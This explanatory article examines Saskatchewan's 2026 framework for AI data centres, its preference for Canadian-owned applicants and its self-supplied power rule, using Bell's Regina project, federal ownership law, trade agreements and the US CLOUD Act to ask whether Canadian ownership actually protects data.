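# Saskatchewan's 2026 framework for AI data centres and its preference for Canadian applicants

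## What Saskatchewan announced in August 2026

On 27 August 2026 the government of Saskatchewan, a province in western Canada, released a Data Centre Framework, which sets out six principles for judging proposals to build AI data centres. The principles favour Canadian-owned companies and require each new data centre to supply its own electricity. Jeremy Harrison, the minister responsible for Crown Investments Corporation (CIC), the holding company for businesses the province owns, presented them. He spoke outside Regina, the provincial capital, at a site where the telecommunications company Bell Canada is building an AI data centre. Because Bell's centre will draw its power from the public grid, the framework does not apply to it.

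### Data centres, megawatts and Crown corporations

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised computers that train AI models, by adjusting them on large quantities of data until they perform well, or run them to answer users' requests. This work keeps thousands of processors busy, and cooling machinery has to remove the heat they give off. The company that owns the building doesn't have to own the computers. At Regina, Bell is spending $1.7 billion on the facility, while its tenants, the companies that install or run their own computers there, would bring in about $10 billion of hardware, according to the public-policy magazine Policy Options.

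Builders and governments usually measure the size of an AI data centre by the rate at which it can draw electricity, in megawatts (MW). Floor area is a poor guide. In a March 2026 release, the Government of Saskatchewan put the Bell development at 90,000 square feet, not much more than a soccer field, yet its capacity is 300 MW. At full capacity, it would use 7,200 megawatt-hours a day. The number of computers is little better as a measure, because owners replace the processors every few years and newer ones do more work for the same electricity. The power supply stays in place, limits how many machines can run at once, and is what an electricity company has to plan around. The federal government also used megawatts in January 2026 when it invited proposals for large AI data centres, which it defined as those above 100 MW, according to the law firm Torys' bulletin *Canada promotes investment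 in sovereign large scale AI data centres* (2026).

Saskatchewan has unusual control over projects of this kind because it owns the electricity company SaskPower, the natural gas company SaskEnergy and the telecommunications company SaskTel. All three are Crown corporations, meaning companies that belong to the government. In neighbouring Alberta, companies that the province does not own generate the electricity and run the telephone network. Bell's project depends on all three Saskatchewan companies. SaskPower is building the transmission connection and expects to finish the first phase by the end of 2026. SaskTel's fibre-optic network will link the site to Bell's national network, and SaskEnergy is to develop the gas infrastructure for on-site gas-fired generation, as the Regina station 620 CKRM reported in March.

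Electricity matters most of the three. Bell's chief executive, Mirko Bibic, confirmed that available power was the main reason for choosing Saskatchewan, Policy Options reported. A data centre proposed for Moose Jaw is not going ahead because it could not get the electrical capacity it needed, according to the Regina station CJME. The province could therefore decide whether a data centre went ahead even before it had a written policy on them.

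### The six principles

Harrison went through the principles one by one at the building site, and Cairns (2026), in *Government introduces framework policy for AI data centre development*, recorded the explanations. The law firm Blakes later examined the wording of the framework in *Shaping Data Centre Development*. From the two accounts, the principles are these:

1. Canadian ownership: the province's "preferred partners" are companies with Canadian owners and a Canadian headquarters.
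2. Data and AI sovereignty: a project must help to protect data storage and computing capacity in Canada, so that Canadian law governs them.
3. Saskatchewan jobs and partnerships: a project must bring significant investment and employment, with priority for local labour, products and skills.
4. Operating experience: the applicant, meaning the company that proposes to build, must be reliable and stable and have a record in the industry.
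5. Self-supplied power: the applicant must build or arrange its own electricity supply at its own cost.
6. Central intake: CIC and the Ministry of Trade and Export Development will jointly receive and judge all applications.

The first and fifth principles have drawn the most attention, and press accounts usually describe both as strict requirements. That is accurate for the own-power rule, but the ownership principle uses the phrase "preferred partners", which is looser than the "must" in headlines. Harrison described the fourth principle more narrowly than the text does. Cairns quoted the minister as wanting "proven and experienced operators in the telecom space", which fits Bell or SaskTel better than a cloud-computing firm or a specialist builder of data centres.

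The sixth principle describes where companies send their proposals and who answers them. Unlike the others, it sets no test for a project to pass. More than 30 applications were already waiting when Harrison spoke, and the province said it would consider all of them under the new principles.

### Length and legal status

The text is short. Brittney Senger, who speaks on AI for the Opposition New Democratic Party (NDP), dismissed it as a "six-point infographic", as Cairns (2026) reported the same afternoon in *NDP blasts government's AI data centre framework*. The government did present the principles as a graphic, which accompanies BNN Bloomberg's *Saskatchewan says new data centres must be Canadian owned* (2026). The document includes a little more than Senger's phrase suggests, because some explanation accompanies the headings. For instance, it gives reasons for the own-power rule and makes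 developers responsible for determining whether they need an environmental impact assessment and for completing one if they do.

On substance, though, an outside reading bears Senger out. Blakes found no minimum number of jobs and no specific test of experience. Nor could the firm tell how large a Canadian share counts as Canadian ownership. It called the framework "high-level" and expected investors to need further details. Public consultation is missing from the six principles as well. The province leaves that to rural municipalities, the local governments of the countryside, which can hold their own consultations before they approve a use of land, according to BNN Bloomberg. (The report came from CTV News, which belongs to Bell's parent company, BCE.)

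The framework is a policy statement without the force of law. Its principles "guide" the assessment of projects, and Blakes mentions no statute or regulation behind them, although the firm names one for Alberta, the Data Centre Regulation. The framework leaves the rules on environmental assessment unchanged, and municipalities appear to keep their authority over planning and development. An applicant that satisfies all six principles may therefore still need a local council's approval and an environmental review. The cabinet can change the principles without new legislation.

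The policy has practical weight because the government controls things applicants need. SaskPower has the exclusive right to supply electricity in the province, and existing rules require consent for on-site generation. Blakes points out that nobody yet knows how the own-power rule will fit with that right, or whether the province will relax the consent requirements. Until it does, a company may need consent to follow the own-power rule.

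### The government's reasons

The government justified the framework on economic and security grounds. *Saskatchewan Prioritizes Canadian Ownership and Sovereignty in New Data Centre Framework* (2026), the provincial news release as published by the Saskatchewan Party Caucus, opens with only economic aims, which are to guide investment, support growth and keep the province competitive for private money. The legal magazine Lexpert summarised the rest of the release in *Saskatchewan's data centre framework aims to support Canadian data and AI sovereignty*. The government's other aims included a consistent and efficient process for judging proposals, real benefits for residents and businesses, and clarity for investors, municipalities and the public. Warren Kaeding, the minister for trade and export development, said the framework gave investors clarity while ensuring that the province managed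 projects responsibly. The radio station CJWW reported that the government said it had drawn on feedback from business, labour, industry, Indigenous partners and the public.

The release gave two practical reasons for the own-power rule. A data centre with its own supply puts less strain on the provincial electricity system, and it leaves intact the capacity that Saskatchewan uses to trade power with other provinces.

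Harrison said "We choose Canada" and put most of the emphasis on security. The minister argued that AI is here to stay and that somebody will build the infrastructure for it. If Canada does not, Harrison told reporters in remarks carried by CJME, it will be built in another country, "and it's likely going to be in the United States", and that country's laws will then govern it. Harrison expects the security of data and AI to matter as much to countries in the long term as energy security does now, so the minister argued that Canada should want the infrastructure on its own soil.

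This argument about location gives a reason to build in Saskatchewan rather than, say, North Dakota, but it does not yet give a reason to prefer a Canadian owner, because a foreign company can also build in Canada. In July the American company Meta announced a $13-billion AI data centre north of Edmonton, in neighbouring Alberta, with a gas-fired power plant to supply it, 650 CKOM reported. Amazon's cloud-computing arm has lobbied Saskatchewan officials for contracts, according to Money.ca's *'Our government chooses Canada'*. To justify preferring a Canadian owner, the argument also needs the premise that a foreign owner's home government could reach data held in Canada or otherwise interfere with the facility.

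Harrison told reporters that the government had felt "from the very, very beginning" that Canadian companies should propose such projects, and that the reasons had become "even more apparent over the course of the last number of weeks". 650 CKOM's report of the remark did not specify which events Harrison had in mind. The most likely candidate is the trade dispute with the United States, since a trade dispute is an obvious reason to worry about who controls the country's computers. Money.ca set the announcement against "escalating trade friction with Washington", but quoted nothing from Harrison to support the connection. Meta's announcement in Alberta also fell within those weeks, but Harrison declined to comment on other provinces' decisions.

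### From March to October 2026

The Bell project was already well advanced when the framework appeared. In February 2026 a rezoning application for the site went before the council of the Rural Municipality of Sherwood, on the edge of Regina. On 16 March Premier Scott Moe and Bibic announced the data centre, which the Government of Saskatchewan said would generate up to $12 billion in economic value. Days later most of the Sherwood council resigned without specifying why. The province appointed four people to restore a quorum, and in April the council approved the project, 650 CKOM reported.

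When Harrison released the framework on 27 August, reporters asked why the public had not seen it before construction began. Harrison answered that the government had already been working with the guidelines in mind, and that it had moved quickly with Bell because SaskPower had electricity to allocate. Senger did not believe him, and asked why the government had not shared the guidelines if they had existed for months, and whether the Moose Jaw proposal had violated them. Harrison's account can be only partly true, because a centre that takes its main supply from SaskPower does not meet the fifth principle. Money.ca reported that Bell's would be the last project to connect directly to the provincial grid.

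Eighteen days later, Bell quadrupled the planned size of its project. Bibic announced the expansion on 14 September at the Canada Investment Summit in Toronto, where Moe and Prime Minister Mark Carney also spoke, according to paNOW's *Bell Canada announces major Sask. AI data centre project expansion* (2026). The new capacity would be 1,200 MW and the capital investment would exceed $50 billion, Karadeglija (2026) reported for the Canadian Press in *Bell AI data centre expansion in Sask. announced at investment summit*.

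The NDP responded the next day by calling for a moratorium on building hyperscale AI data centres, the largest kind, according to The Canadian Press' *Saskatchewan NDP calls for moratorium on construction of data centres* (2026). Friesen (2026) pointed out the same day, in *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum*, that the enlarged plan still needed customers, power and approvals. In a 16 September interview published as 650 CKOM's *Power, jobs and costs* (2026), the radio host Evan Bray asked Harrison whether the expansion was a done deal, and the minister replied, "This project is going forward." Harrison also repeated his security argument in the interview, this time listing control of AI and data alongside food security as well as energy security.

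On 1 October Harrison returned to the site to mark the progress of construction. *Bell's Saskatchewan AI Data Centre Takes Shape Ahead of 2027 Opening* (Quintet, 2026) reported that more than 500 people were working there, all four buildings of the first phase were taking shape, and Bell expected to open the first data hall in the first half of 2027. The Opposition again called on the province to consult before building, according to *Construction of Bell Canada's AI data centre in Saskatchewan scaling up* (Simes, 2026).

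## Who counts as Canadian under the ownership principle

Press reports make the ownership principle sound stricter than the phrase "preferred partners", which Blakes quotes from the framework. The Canadian Press report carried by 650 CKOM opened with the statement that new data centres "must be Canadian-owned", which would exclude foreign-owned applicants. If the province only prefers Canadian companies, foreign ones can still apply, but at a disadvantage.

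### Requirement or preference

Several outlets described Canadian ownership as a requirement. A week after the announcement, *Data centres not yet on tap in northern Sask* (McNeil, 2026) listed it among the framework's "requirements". Money.ca went furthest, writing that provincial officials considered domestic ownership "non-negotiable", but it quoted no official saying so. Other reports mixed strict and flexible wording. BNN Bloomberg used "must" in its headline but began by saying that the province was "prioritizing" Canadian ownership. CJME called a Canadian applicant one of the top two requirements, then explained that the province would evaluate applications with the framework "as a guideline".

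The wording favours the looser reading, because preferring some partners implies that the government could accept others. Harrison's remarks at the building site also support that reading. The minister called self-supplied power "a requirement" and said that a project "must contribute" to Canadian sovereignty, but said only that it was "important for Canadian companies to be the proponent companies". Cairns reported that Harrison put ownership at the top of the list for data security, which shows how much it matters to the government but does not make it a condition.

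The government's headline, which the Saskatchewan Party Caucus reproduced, uses the word "prioritizing" for Canadian ownership. The word is weak evidence that ownership is only a preference, because Singh (2026), in *Saskatchewan unveils framework prioritizing Canadian-owned data-centre projects*, summarised the release with the same verb and also applied it to self-supplied power, which is compulsory. Blakes listed whether ownership is "a strict requirement or a preference" among its open questions.

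The two readings may have the same effect in practice. A preference matters only when applicants compete for something. Until August they competed for SaskPower's electricity, but new applicants must supply their own, and the six principles do not limit the number of projects. If the province approves every foreign-owned project that passes the other tests, the preference does little beyond perhaps moving Canadian applicants up the queue. Rejecting such projects because of their owners would make ownership a requirement. The government could also reject a foreign-owned project under the second principle for not contributing to Canadian sovereignty.

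### What "Canadian-owned" leaves open

Blakes asks whether less than 100 per cent Canadian ownership would qualify. A 100 per cent threshold would exclude almost every company on a stock exchange, including Bell's parent, BCE, whose shares trade in New York as well as Toronto. A bare majority would let a foreign investor hold 49 per cent. Saskatchewan would also have to specify whether it is measuring investment or voting power. A company can issue shares with many votes to its founders and shares with few or none to its investors, so an investor may supply most of the money and have little say, or the reverse.

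Saskatchewan encourages Indigenous partnerships, participation or equity in new projects, according to Lexpert, but sets no percentage for that either. Policy Options, which argued that Indigenous equity should be compulsory in data centre agreements, pointed to Cedar LNG, a gas-export project in British Columbia in which the Haisla Nation owns 50.1 per cent.

Listed companies are also hard to classify, because their shareholders change every trading day. The federal Telecommunications Act already has a test for large telephone companies. Canadians must hold at least 80 per cent of the company's voting shares and 80 per cent of its board seats, and non-Canadians must not otherwise control it. A parent company that holds those shares generally counts as Canadian if Canadians hold two-thirds of its votes. Saskatchewan could have used this test, which would have suited a policy that began with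 Bell, a telephone company.

JD Supra's *Data Centre Opportunities* notes that data centres are capital-intensive and that their financing often raises regulatory issues. A developer may be wholly Canadian-owned and still owe a foreign bank most of the cost of its building. Loan contracts commonly restrict what a borrower may sell or whom it may merge with, and they let the lender seize the assets if the borrower stops paying. The ownership principle refers to owners and headquarters, so on its face foreign debt doesn't count against an applicant, even though a default could put the facility under foreign control after approval.

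A foreign company's Canadian subsidiary may have a Canadian head office, a Canadian president and thousands of Canadian staff. Under the framework, applicants should also have Canadian owners, which should exclude such a subsidiary. To apply that consistently, the province would have to trace ownership to the top of the corporate chain, because a foreign parent can place a Canadian holding company between itself and the applicant. The province would also need to define "headquartered", which could refer to the registered address or the place where senior managers work.

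The largest gap concerns tenants. Blakes could not tell whether the principle applies to the landlord, the companies that lease space, or both. Harrison spoke of "proponent companies", meaning those that apply to build. The minister also called Bell, the landlord at Regina, "our partner", which suggests that "preferred partners" are applicants. Going by the Regina figures, a test that applies only to the landlord would cover a small part of the investment, since Bell's $1.7 billion is about a seventh of the total once the tenants' $10 billion of hardware is included.

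### How federal law defines Canadian control

The Investment Canada Act, the federal law on foreign investment, answers most of these questions. It distinguishes a Canadian business from a Canadian-controlled one. A Canadian business is any business carried on in Canada that has a place of business, workers and assets in the country, so a foreign company's subsidiary can easily be one. Control depends on votes, and the Act works through the possibilities in order:

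1. If one Canadian, or a group of Canadians who vote together, owns a majority of the votes, the company is Canadian-controlled.
2. If one non-Canadian, or a group of non-Canadians who vote together, owns a majority, it is not.
3. If Canadians own most of the votes but no person or group has a majority, the company is Canadian-controlled as long as no non-Canadian controls it in fact through its votes.
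4. If Canadians own less than a majority, the Act presumes foreign control. The company can rebut this by showing that a Canadian controls it in fact, or that nobody does through votes and two-thirds of its directors are Canadian.

A shareholder with 35 per cent of the votes, for example, has "control in fact" if it wins every decision because the other holders are small and scattered. When a Canadian and a non-Canadian each own half of a corporation, the Act treats it as foreign. Ordinary loans do not affect the result because they carry no votes. The federal minister can also find that a foreign state-owned enterprise controls a company that would otherwise count as Canadian.

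The Act uses this definition to determine which investors must notify the federal government and which must wait for its approval. A non-Canadian starting a new business in Canada usually only has to give notice, although the government can review any foreign investment that may harm national security. Saskatchewan's principle is about whom the province should favour, so the province need not copy the federal test. But nothing in Blakes' account suggests that the framework adopted this definition or supplied another.

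### Four invented applicants

The first example is a publicly traded Canadian telephone company with its head office in Montreal. Canadians hold 75 per cent of the votes, and no foreign shareholder has more than 8 per cent. The company is Canadian-controlled under the third federal rule. It meets the framework's headquarters requirement, and it would fail the ownership requirement only if the government set the threshold above 75 per cent. That is unlikely, because the government has treated a listed company as its partner from the start. The framework also doesn't define a "significant" number of jobs. When asked what would count, Harrison pointed to the Bell project as the probable benchmark, CJME reported. If officials fill the gaps in the ownership principle the same way, a company that resembles Bell would qualify as Canadian.

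The second applicant is a Calgary developer with a Canadian founder and 70 per cent of its capital from a US investment fund. The text establishes little beyond the fact that its headquarters qualifies. If the fund's shares carry 70 per cent of the votes, the developer is foreign under federal law, and it would be hard to call it Canadian-owned. If the founder instead kept 60 per cent of the votes when the fund invested, federal law treats the company as Canadian-controlled, though most of the profit may go to the United States. Saskatchewan's text does not distinguish the two cases, so the government could accept both, reject both or treat them differently. Before signing with an investor, a developer in this position needs to know how much foreign capital it may raise, but it can't find that out from the framework.

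The text is clearer about the Canadian subsidiary of a US cloud company. Even if its Toronto head office satisfies the headquarters half of the phrase, its owner is American, so it is not a preferred partner on any ordinary reading. The text leaves the consequence to the government. Officials could refuse the application, let it wait behind Canadian ones, or approve it because it offers many jobs and its own power plant. They could also cite the sovereignty principle as a reason to refuse.

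The fourth applicant is a property company wholly owned by Canadians, with its head office in Regina. It plans to build a data centre and lease every room to a US cloud company, which will install and run all the computers. If the principle applies only to the applicant, this company is the most Canadian of the four. It would also count as Canadian under the federal definition, since the lease gives the tenant no votes in the applicant, though the tenant might have to notify Ottawa of its own new business. If the principle also covers tenants, the project fails it completely.

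Bell's Regina project suggests that the government would accept such a landlord. The project's tenants include US companies, and Harrison said the province already had the guidelines in mind when it worked with Bell. The precedent is imperfect because the framework does not formally apply to Bell. Policy Options defines sovereignty more strictly, saying it "means the operator answers only to Canadian law". A US cloud company remains subject to US law wherever it rents space, so under that definition the lease would satisfy the first principle but not the second.

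The last two applicants could house the same computers, run by the same US company for the same customers. They differ in who owns the building and collects the rent. If the framework favours the landlord and turns away the subsidiary, a US cloud company could get around the ownership principle by renting from a Canadian landlord. The rule would still direct construction contracts and rent to Canadian firms, an economic benefit the government also wants, but it would have much less effect on who controls the computers.

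By contrast, in its call for large data centres, *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, the federal innovation department (ISED) prefers projects that "maximize the use of Canadian partners and supply chains". Applicants can do this to varying degrees, whoever owns them.

### Trade agreements and foreign investors

The Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA), which took effect in July 2020, contains a "national treatment" rule. Each country must treat investors from the other two no less favourably than its own investors in like circumstances, including when they establish a business. The rule also covers governments below the national level, so a province must treat U.S. and Mexican investors at least as well as the best-treated Canadian investor in like circumstances.

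The agreement allows several exceptions. Canada could keep, renew or amend provincial measures that conflicted with the rule if they were already in force in 2020, as long as the amendments did not make the conflict worse. National treatment does not apply to government purchasing or subsidies, so a province may buy computing services from a Canadian company because it is Canadian. A separate article lets a country take measures that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, which leaves much of the judgment to the government that invokes it. Harrison's comparison of AI infrastructure with energy security is the kind of argument a government would make under that article. It is less clear whether the article would cover a preference for Canadian landlords with foreign tenants, since the measure would need some connection with security.

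CUSMA's digital trade chapter bars a government from requiring a company from another member country to use or locate computing facilities in the government's territory as a condition of doing business there. The chapter exempts government purchasing and information that a company holds or processes for a government, so a province can insist that its own health or tax records stay in Canada. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, which links Canada with Japan, Australia and other countries, has a similar rule with a wider exception. It permits a location requirement that serves a legitimate public policy objective, if the requirement is not a disguised restriction on trade and goes no further than the objective needs.

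These location rules and the national treatment rule cover different subjects. The location rules stop a government from forcing a company to keep computers in the country. The investment rules govern who may own a data centre that a company wants to build there. Saskatchewan's principle concerns ownership, and Blakes does not test it against either set of rules.

A US company that believed a province had broken CUSMA could not bring its own claim against Canada before an international tribunal. The agreement ended that procedure between the two countries, apart from a three-year transition period for older investments, which ended in 2023. The US government would have to bring the complaint against Canada instead. The principle's weak wording might help the province in such a dispute, because the US would first have to show that the province had actually treated a foreign investor worse.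 A recorded refusal on grounds of ownership would be much better evidence of this than the phrase "preferred partners".

### Lobbying by foreign companies

The evidence that foreign companies have sought access to Saskatchewan is thin. Money.ca, citing public registry records, reports that Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services, lobbied for contracts for cloud-based services and infrastructure support. The report appears under a heading about foreign technology giants pushing for access while the province holds firm on ownership. But a company can sell cloud services to a government from computers it already has elsewhere, so the records as described do not show that Amazon wanted to build in Saskatchewan. Money.ca also gives no date for the lobbying, so it may have come well before the framework and had nothing to do with it.

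McKay, a reporter for the Investigative Journalism Foundation, used the provincial lobbyist registry to show that Bell began approaching the government in October 2025, about five months before the Regina announcement. The lobbying became Bell's largest effort in the province to date. Both companies had dealings with the government, but only Bell's have a documented connection to a data centre.

The queue of applications would be a better guide to foreign interest than the registry. But McNeil reported that the province has not said where the proposed sites are, and press accounts of the queue do not break it down by nationality. It is therefore impossible to say how many of the waiting companies the preference for Canadian owners would disadvantage.

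## Whether Canadian ownership protects data

Saskatchewan's preference for Canadian owners rests on a claim about which country's laws apply to a data centre. In the government's news release, which Lexpert quoted, Harrison said that building in Canada would "ensure Canadian data is protected by Canadian laws and regulations". That is true of any data centre in the province, whoever owns it, because Canadian law applies to companies and equipment on Canadian territory. But another country's law can apply at the same time. A US company that runs computers near Regina must obey US courts as well as Canadian ones, so Canadian ownership adds protection only if it prevents US law from applying.

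### Residency and sovereignty

Data residency means that data is stored and processed inside a given country. Data sovereignty means that the data, and whoever controls it, are subject only to that country's law. An inspector can check residency by locating the machines, but sovereignty depends on who can retrieve the data and which governments can give those people orders. A file kept only on a disk in Saskatchewan still lacks sovereignty if an engineer in California can copy it, because a US court can order the engineer's employer to produce it.

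Some definitions of sovereignty are less strict. The Government of Canada's *Digital Sovereignty* describes it as the government's capacity to manage and protect its own systems, wherever the technology is developed or hosted. Under that definition, a department could use a foreign supplier and remain sovereign if it kept enough control. The consulting firm Deloitte ties sovereignty to control and jurisdiction, and warns against confusing it with a policy of favouring Canadian firms. BetaKit's *What Canada's AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty* criticizes Ottawa for applying the word to different projects on different terms.

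Saskatchewan lists ownership and sovereignty as separate principles, which is compatible with Deloitte's distinction. Harrison's argument for building in Canada was about location. It implies that residency is necessary for sovereignty, but not that it is sufficient.

### How a CLOUD Act demand works

Critics of the Bell project cite a US law, the CLOUD Act, which grew out of a 2013 warrant for emails that Microsoft stored on a server in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that a US warrant had no force there, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress settled the matter in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, by requiring companies to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

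The Act extended the reach of orders that already existed under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. A demand runs roughly as follows:

1. Investigators in a criminal case obtain an order. For the contents of files or messages they generally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A subpoena is enough for basic records such as a customer's name and billing details.
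2. They serve the order on a company that provides communications, storage or processing services and is under US jurisdiction. A company with its headquarters in the United States plainly is. A foreign company may be, if it does enough business there, and a court decides that on the facts.
3. The provider works out whether it has the data in its possession, custody or control.
4. The provider hands the data over or asks a court to cancel or narrow the order. If it loses and still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt. A court can also forbid the provider to tell its customer.

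The Act doesn't define "possession, custody, or control". Possession and custody cover data on machines that the provider runs, but control is wider. US courts ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain the data, and some ask only whether it could obtain the data in practice. A US parent can therefore control data that its Canadian subsidiary holds if the parent can log in to the subsidiary's systems or order the subsidiary to send a copy. A landlord who has a key to the computer room but can't read the disks is much less able to produce the data.

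A provider can object on ordinary grounds, for instance that a warrant is too broad. The Act also gives it 14 days to file a special motion if disclosure would conflict with foreign law. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Where there is no agreement, the provider has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which a judge weighs American interests against those of the other country. That argument is weak unless the provider can cite a Canadian law that forbids the disclosure.

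Britain and Australia have agreements in force with the United States. Canada and the United States announced in March 2022 that they had begun negotiating one, and talks continued in 2025. Neither Policy Options nor the other 2026 criticism of the Bell project discussed below mentions a concluded agreement, which is weak evidence that there was none. Relations have since worsened. *Canada's Data Isn't Sovereign If Trump Can Demand It* (Hislop, 2026) describes a collapse of trade negotiations between the two countries in the weeks before September.

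Without an agreement, a provider holding Canadian data cannot use the special motion. But an agreement would require Canada to lift legal restrictions that keep providers from answering US orders directly. Canadian-owned companies might then lose some of the protection their ownership now gives them.

### One file in three arrangements

Suppose a clinic in Regina sends patient records to a data centre outside the city so that an AI model can search them for early signs of kidney disease. US investigators suspect some of the patients of fraud and obtain a warrant for the records. In each arrangement below, Canadian police could ask a Canadian judge for an order against whoever holds the records. Whether the US warrant works depends on who runs the computers and who can read what is on them.

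If a Canadian owner runs its own computers and does no business in the United States, US investigators have nobody to serve with a warrant. They would have to send a request to Ottawa under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty, and a Canadian judge would decide whether to order disclosure. This is the protection that Harrison promises.

The protection from Canadian ownership is less certain if the company also does business in the United States. Bell's parent, BCE, lists its shares in New York and has a US subsidiary, Ziply Fiber, an internet provider in the northwestern United States that it bought in 2025. US investigators could argue that these ties put Bell's Canadian data within a US court's power. The ties don't do so automatically, because US courts usually treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate companies. But if Bell lost and refused to comply, its American assets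 would be at risk.

**A Canadian owner with a US tenant.** The owner rents space to a US cloud company, which installs its own servers, an arrangement called colocation. Fasken (2026), a law firm, distinguishes retail colocation, in which many tenants rent racks or cages on short leases, from wholesale colocation, in which a tenant rents a larger part of the building for longer. In both, the clinic deals with the tenant, whose servers hold the file. Investigators serve the warrant at the tenant's American head office. The tenant can copy the file over the network and hand it over, and the owner may never find out.

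A court could make the landlord disclose who rents the room, how much power the tenant uses and who has entered. Police with a Canadian warrant could also enter and seize the machines. The landlord cannot disclose records it cannot read, and its nationality does not stop the US warrant. In 2025 Anton Carniaux, a senior legal executive at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that Microsoft could not guarantee that French public data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He added that this had not happened.

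**A US cloud service with keys held by the customer.** The clinic encrypts the file before sending it to a US cloud company in the same building, and keeps the keys in Regina. The US company must still obey the warrant, but it can hand over only the scrambled file and its own account records, such as the customer's name, login times and the file's size. The Act does not require a provider to decrypt data for which it has no key. To read the file, investigators need the keys from the clinic, which is in Canada and beyond the warrant's reach. For storage, this protects the file's contents better than the second arrangement, even if the clinic's landlord there is wholly Canadian.

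The protection is weaker for AI work. A model cannot ordinarily search an encrypted file, so the clinic has to release the key, or the readable records, to the machines that do the processing. During processing, the US company may be able to see the data. Some processors reduce this exposure by keeping data encrypted in memory and shielding it even from the company running the machine, but the clinic then has to trust the chip and its setup. The clinic should also check where its keys are stored, because cloud companies often sell "customer-managed" keys that sit in the company's own key store, where the company may be able to use them.

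In all three arrangements, a provider that deletes the file and the model's answers when the job ends has little left to disclose. The owner of the building affects what can be disclosed only when it also runs the computers.

### Bell's tenants and its sovereign capacity

Bell's first 300 MW near Regina follow the second arrangement. *Bell goes even bigger on AI with a huge Saskatchewan data centre* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Cerebras would take 160 MW and CoreWeave the other 140 MW, filling the building. Cerebras, based in California, designs unusually large AI chips and runs a cloud service on them. CoreWeave, based in New Jersey, rents out Nvidia processors to clients such as Microsoft and OpenAI. US investigators can serve legal demands on either company in the United States. *Opportunity Knocks*, a June 2026 University of Regina policy paper by Longo and Hurlbert, describes both as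 serving global customers, so much of the data in the building may have no connection with Canada.

Bell has promised that "a significant portion" of the centre's electrical power will go to sovereign AI computing for government agencies, researchers and enterprises in Canada, according to Pipeline's *Bell AI Fabric Expands National Network*, which reprinted the March announcement. The Government of Saskatchewan's *Saskatchewan Welcomes Historic Investment, New Jobs and Partnerships* (2026) made the same promise about computing power. These are different quantities, because a newer processor does more work with each megawatt. Neither announcement includes a figure for the portion.

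Both announcements promised that the data would remain in Canada and meet strict "chain-of-custody and residency requirements". The promise therefore covers where the data is kept and whether there is a record of who has handled it. Neither announcement claimed that the data would be beyond the reach of US law.

It is unclear where the sovereign portion fits in the building. Wealth Professional's *Bell to invest $1.7 billion in Saskatchewan AI data centre build* reported that Bell had allocated all 300 MW to the two tenants but had also reserved a significant amount of computing for its own clients. Both statements can be true if Bell's clients use the tenants' machines. A Bell spokesperson told Hemmadi that Bell could sell some of Cerebras's processing power to government and business clients. The provincial release described AI work running on the platforms of Bell and its tenant, with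 storage in Bell's "sovereign AI cloud".

If that is the plan, a Canadian company would store the clinic's file and send it to a US company whenever a model had to process it. A warrant served on Cerebras could require it to hand over any data it held during processing or kept afterwards. Bell could reduce the risk by running the Cerebras machines itself and denying Cerebras remote access, which would make the arrangement similar to the first of the three. Bell has not published terms that show whether it will do this.

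The terms Bell has described are commercial. Bibic told Hemmadi that the tenants had made long-term commitments and upfront payments, which protect Bell's revenue. Policy Options found no public document that defined how much capacity Canadian users would get, how anyone would track the data, or what "sovereign" legally required of Bell and its tenants.

Bell Canada's *Bell AI Fabric to expand nation-building project in Saskatchewan* (2026), the September release on the enlarged project, did not give those definitions. It referred to Bell's commitments to "Canadian control" and "data sovereignty" and quoted Moe as saying that a Canadian company would store the data under Canadian rules. It set aside no share of the new capacity for Canadian users, and Bell still had to find customers for it.

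Those customers need not be American. In June, according to Bell Canada's *Bell AI Fabric, Cohere, Hypertec and BUZZ HPC announce landmark deal* (2026), Bell agreed to an infrastructure deal with the Toronto AI developer Cohere, the Montreal hardware company Hypertec and BUZZ HPC, which sells AI computing. This group still has an American connection, because BUZZ's parent, Hive Digital Technologies, lists its shares on Nasdaq as well as in Toronto.

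A member of George Gordon First Nation, which has a workforce agreement with Bell, challenged the company's sovereignty claim. In a private submission released as the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Formal Request for Designation* (2026), the member asked the federal environment minister to order an assessment of the project, partly because the CLOUD Act applies according to who controls data rather than where it is stored. The submission cited a federal white paper's conclusion that Canada would lack full sovereignty over its data as long as a provider operating in Canada was subject to foreign law.

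That part of the argument is sound, but the submission goes too far in claiming that Canadian courts and Parliament will have no jurisdiction over the most sensitive data in the building. They would keep their authority over companies and machines in Saskatchewan, though they would share it with US courts.

### Beveridge's definition and the case for leverage

Ben Beveridge, who runs an advisory practice in Saskatchewan, argued in Policy Options in April 2026 that keeping data in the country amounts only to residency, and that sovereignty requires an operator that answers to Canadian law alone. Both Regina tenants are US companies, so by this strict definition the data they hold is not sovereign, even if their landlord is Canadian. Beveridge concluded that "sovereign" would remain a marketing label until the province defined it in law.

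The definition is so strict that Bell itself may not meet it, given its parent's US business. It also goes further than the test Ottawa adopted in November 2026 for a computing fund. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, reported that the fund subsidises computing from Canadian-owned and Canadian-controlled providers. Geist (2026), in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, finds that even this test, which requires ultimate Canadian ownership and data processing in Canada, falls short on data sovereignty.

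The best reply to Beveridge is that Canada can't be completely independent, but a Canadian site and owner still give it leverage it would not have over a data centre in North Dakota. GoGeomatics' *The Sovereign Illusion* argues more generally that Canada needs foreign hardware and cloud services, so it should use its energy, minerals and data rules to protect itself from coercion.

Canada would have several forms of leverage over data held in Saskatchewan. A Canadian court can order people at the site to preserve data or give police access, and can punish them if they refuse. Under the Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act, the federal attorney general can forbid people in Canada to produce records for a foreign court whose demand infringes Canadian sovereignty. Such an order would also create the conflict of laws that a US tenant needs to argue that an American judge should defer to Canadian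 law as a matter of comity.

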